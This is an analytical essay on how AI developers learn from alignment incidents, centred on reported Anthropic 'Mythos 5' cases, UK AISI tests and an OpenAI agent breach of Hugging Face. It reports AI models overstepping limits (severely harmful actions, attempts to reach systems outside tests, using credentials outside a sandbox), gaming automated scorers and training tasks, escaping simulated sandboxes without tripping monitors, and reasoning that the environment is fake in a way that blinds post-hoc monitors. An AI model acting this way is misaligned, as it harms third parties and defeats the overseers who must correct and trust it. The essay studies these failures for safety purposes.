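Anthropic did have a partial remedy: early versions of training tasks that were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. The company now calls this a mistake. The choice was understandable given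 the evidence at the time, but a team that had taken the earlier examples more seriously might have wanted stronger evidence before dropping the tasks.

In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Noticing the failure

Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, although the transcript had been in its files all along. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This larger search found no other case as severe as the four.

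Anthropic also checked whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The biased reasoning that helped cause the attack would also have hidden it from the monitor, so a company would tend to miss this failure every time. The company's newer monitors, which can stop a run as it happens, caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic built them after discovering the first incidents.

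A different kind of alarm, a security alert, revealed a near miss at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off the alert. The model did no damage, and the institute noticed the attempt without having to understand the model's reasoning.

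Failures are becoming harder to notice by reading a model's reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The institute's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described how oversight might degrade, covering both monitoring and incident investigation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties have weakened faster than the institute expected.

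The institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In another test, the institute told models to leave a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

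The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the 36% in which it tried). An earlier model that never refused and escaped unnoticed 14% of the time would have a similar overall rate. The result is good evidence that the newer model is better at escaping unnoticed, but much weaker evidence that it would do so more often. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

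OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. They measured how well models reason without writing the reasoning down and how well models can control what they write, but acknowledge that both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

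The count of near misses may fall only because monitors are catching fewer of them, just as an airline's count can change because its reporting has changed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

### Mild and severe cases of the same behavior

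Anthropic's account implies that mild and severe biased reasoning are related. If they had the same causes in similar proportions, as the common-cause hypothesis claims, the models that had mild cases more often should also have had severe cases more often. Anthropic measured both, using its training records and simulated tests it built after the incidents.

| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Test runs with a severely harmful action | Test runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
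|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the fewest mild cases and by far the most severe ones. The comparison is rough because it covers only four models, which trained on different mixtures of tasks. Still, a manager at Anthropic who watched the overall count of mild cases would have had no reason to worry about Mythos 5 in particular.

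It would have helped more to count only the cases in which the model used the excuse that nothing was real, as Mythos 5 did in the incident. That excuse appeared in only 0.5% of the mild cases, while in about 42% the model broke a rule because it thought the tests would not check. Within one group of computer tasks, Mythos 5 used the excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in 0.65% of episodes early in its training, several times the rate in the other models, which Anthropic measured late in their training. By the end of training, the rate for Mythos 5 had fallen to 0.14%, below the 0.21% for Opus 5, so even this count could have misled somebody who checked only once.

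Impossible tasks may be a more useful cause to look for. Many of the computer tasks in which Mythos 5 made this excuse could not be solved because of a flaw in their design. UK AISI's near miss also happened in a test that nobody could solve, and OpenAI's agents gathered around tasks that its models had never solved. A company can check whether each task has a solution within the rules before it runs a model for 30 hours. This check is easy for a routine office task but much harder for a test at the limit of what models can do, where the most capable models will be working.

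### From one model to the next

The clearest sign that Anthropic's newer models behave better comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

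However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. For suspicion alone to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, the model would have had to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it always behaved well when it suspected a test and was otherwise as reckless as Mythos 5.

How much of the improvement suspicion could explain depends on which of the two available measures is used. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped Mythos 5.2's behavior in 43% of its audit transcripts, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Suspicion at that level would have lowered the rate only to about 22%, so most of the improvement would be real. But in a test by UK AISI, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment test 96% of the time, which would be enough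 to explain the whole fall. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox even though awareness of being tested affected its behavior less often (36%), which is some evidence against suspicion as the explanation.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. A model may behave better if it thinks somebody is judging it, but worse if it thinks its environment isn't real. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect. Running the same scenarios with more and less realistic details would give at least a rough estimate.

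Even if the improvement is entirely real, it may not have come from studying the incidents. Biased reasoning had already fallen in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was not tracking it when it trained them. The company tentatively credits other changes, including repairing or removing training tasks that rewarded cheating. It found most of the flawed computer tasks through routine monitoring. A broken training task is a very minor failure, so if Anthropic is right, this is some of the best evidence that handling small failures can prevent serious ones, including some the company wasn't thinking about.

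One experiment supports training models on more tasks that reward respecting limits. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of successive models, because both versions started from the same point. But the experiment used only 12 simulated scenarios, and another model scored them.

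Unlike a redesigned valve, which stays in the rocket, a fix like this does not carry over by itself, because a company has to decide again what to include each time it trains a model. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs of the simulated incident, but the later Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think a new one is unlikely to have severe problems that nobody has found. It also acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which makes this argument weakest when a company trains a much more capable model.

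Simpler fixes may not last through even one task. None of the prompts in the four incidents had told the models which systems were off limits, so an obvious fix is to tell them. When Anthropic inserted a reminder immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. The full run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so one sentence at the beginning might have had very little effect.

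### What the people keep

Anthropic's staff learned something about judgment from the incidents. In July the company described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept saying that everything was simulated. By early September, after testing that explanation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. This lesson should remain useful with later models, whether or not they share Mythos 5's particular faults.

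The new tests have also lasted so far. Anthropic made its simulated versions of the incidents a standard part of testing before release, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful content to public software repositories, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tests have lasted only about two months, but many safety programmes elsewhere, such as the railroads', have failed sooner than one might expect.

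Knowledge about particular models goes out of date much faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, and conduct a new review after serious incidents. A company could treat its own lessons the same way, dropping "Mythos 5 stops if we remind it of the rules" when it replaces the model but keeping "check whether the task has a solution".

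It is less clear how much judgment people will acquire if AI does most of the investigating. No team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so using Claude was reasonable. But an engineer who reads only the few cases Claude selects may never learn what it overlooks. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry that organizations will keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinize what machines recommend. Their paper proposes a framework and does not measure how often this happens. As a precaution, staff could, with little effort, read a random sample of the transcripts Claude dismissed.

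Commercial pressure may be a greater threat to what a team has learned. Anthropic promises not to trade alignment for usability in this way again as it trains more powerful models. Nobody will know how firm that promise is until the company has another model that behaves slightly better in tests but annoys employees.

### Failures that practice may not reach

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if people can build an AI system, see what goes wrong and fix it, they will probably make it safe. Most of the remaining danger therefore lies in cases where this process fails, because the problem stays hidden or because the first serious failure leaves nobody able to try again. On this view, practice with visible failures mostly prepares a team for problems it would have solved anyway. It could also do harm if staff train away the visible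 signs of a problem without fixing the cause.

The best reply is that a team can create hidden failures on purpose and practise finding them. For example, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did. Because the staff know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether their tests and monitors would have caught it. This answers only part of the objection, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and the practice doesn't give them a way to recover from a failure that allows no second attempt.

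Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR, worries that later warnings may be concealed. The agents in that breach were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden what they were doing, that future agents may do so, and that companies might also play down what they find. Staff who had learned to recognize clumsy misbehavior could then see none and wrongly conclude that the agents were safe.

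However, an agent doesn't control all the evidence, and neither does the company that runs it. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and UK AISI's near miss set off an ordinary security alert. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal anything in its four incidents, but a transcript might look the same if concealment had succeeded, so this is weak evidence about future models. Another organization's records are a better safeguard, but they reveal only misbehavior that reaches that organization's systems.

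The security researcher Johann Rehberger is more concerned with products already on sale. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he argues that companies treat model output as reliable when it isn't, and assume a system is secure because no attack has succeeded. For example, an AI agent that reads email might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. If a thousand messages cause no trouble, the user may stop checking what the agent does. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the same process, in which people who find a system satisfactory come to rely on it faster than the evidence justifies, and severe failures are too rare to correct them.

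Companies can reply that they warn users about these attacks, that most mistakes in ordinary use are easy to undo, and that they have added safeguards as agents have gained more freedom. This is a good defence of letting an agent sort email, if somebody has tested the safeguards against the harm they are meant to prevent. Anthropic checked a safeguard in its coding tool that reviews each action an agent proposes. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's in another incident. In a third, involving an internal research model, it would have blocked only 7%, possibly because the attack looked so much like a normal exercise.
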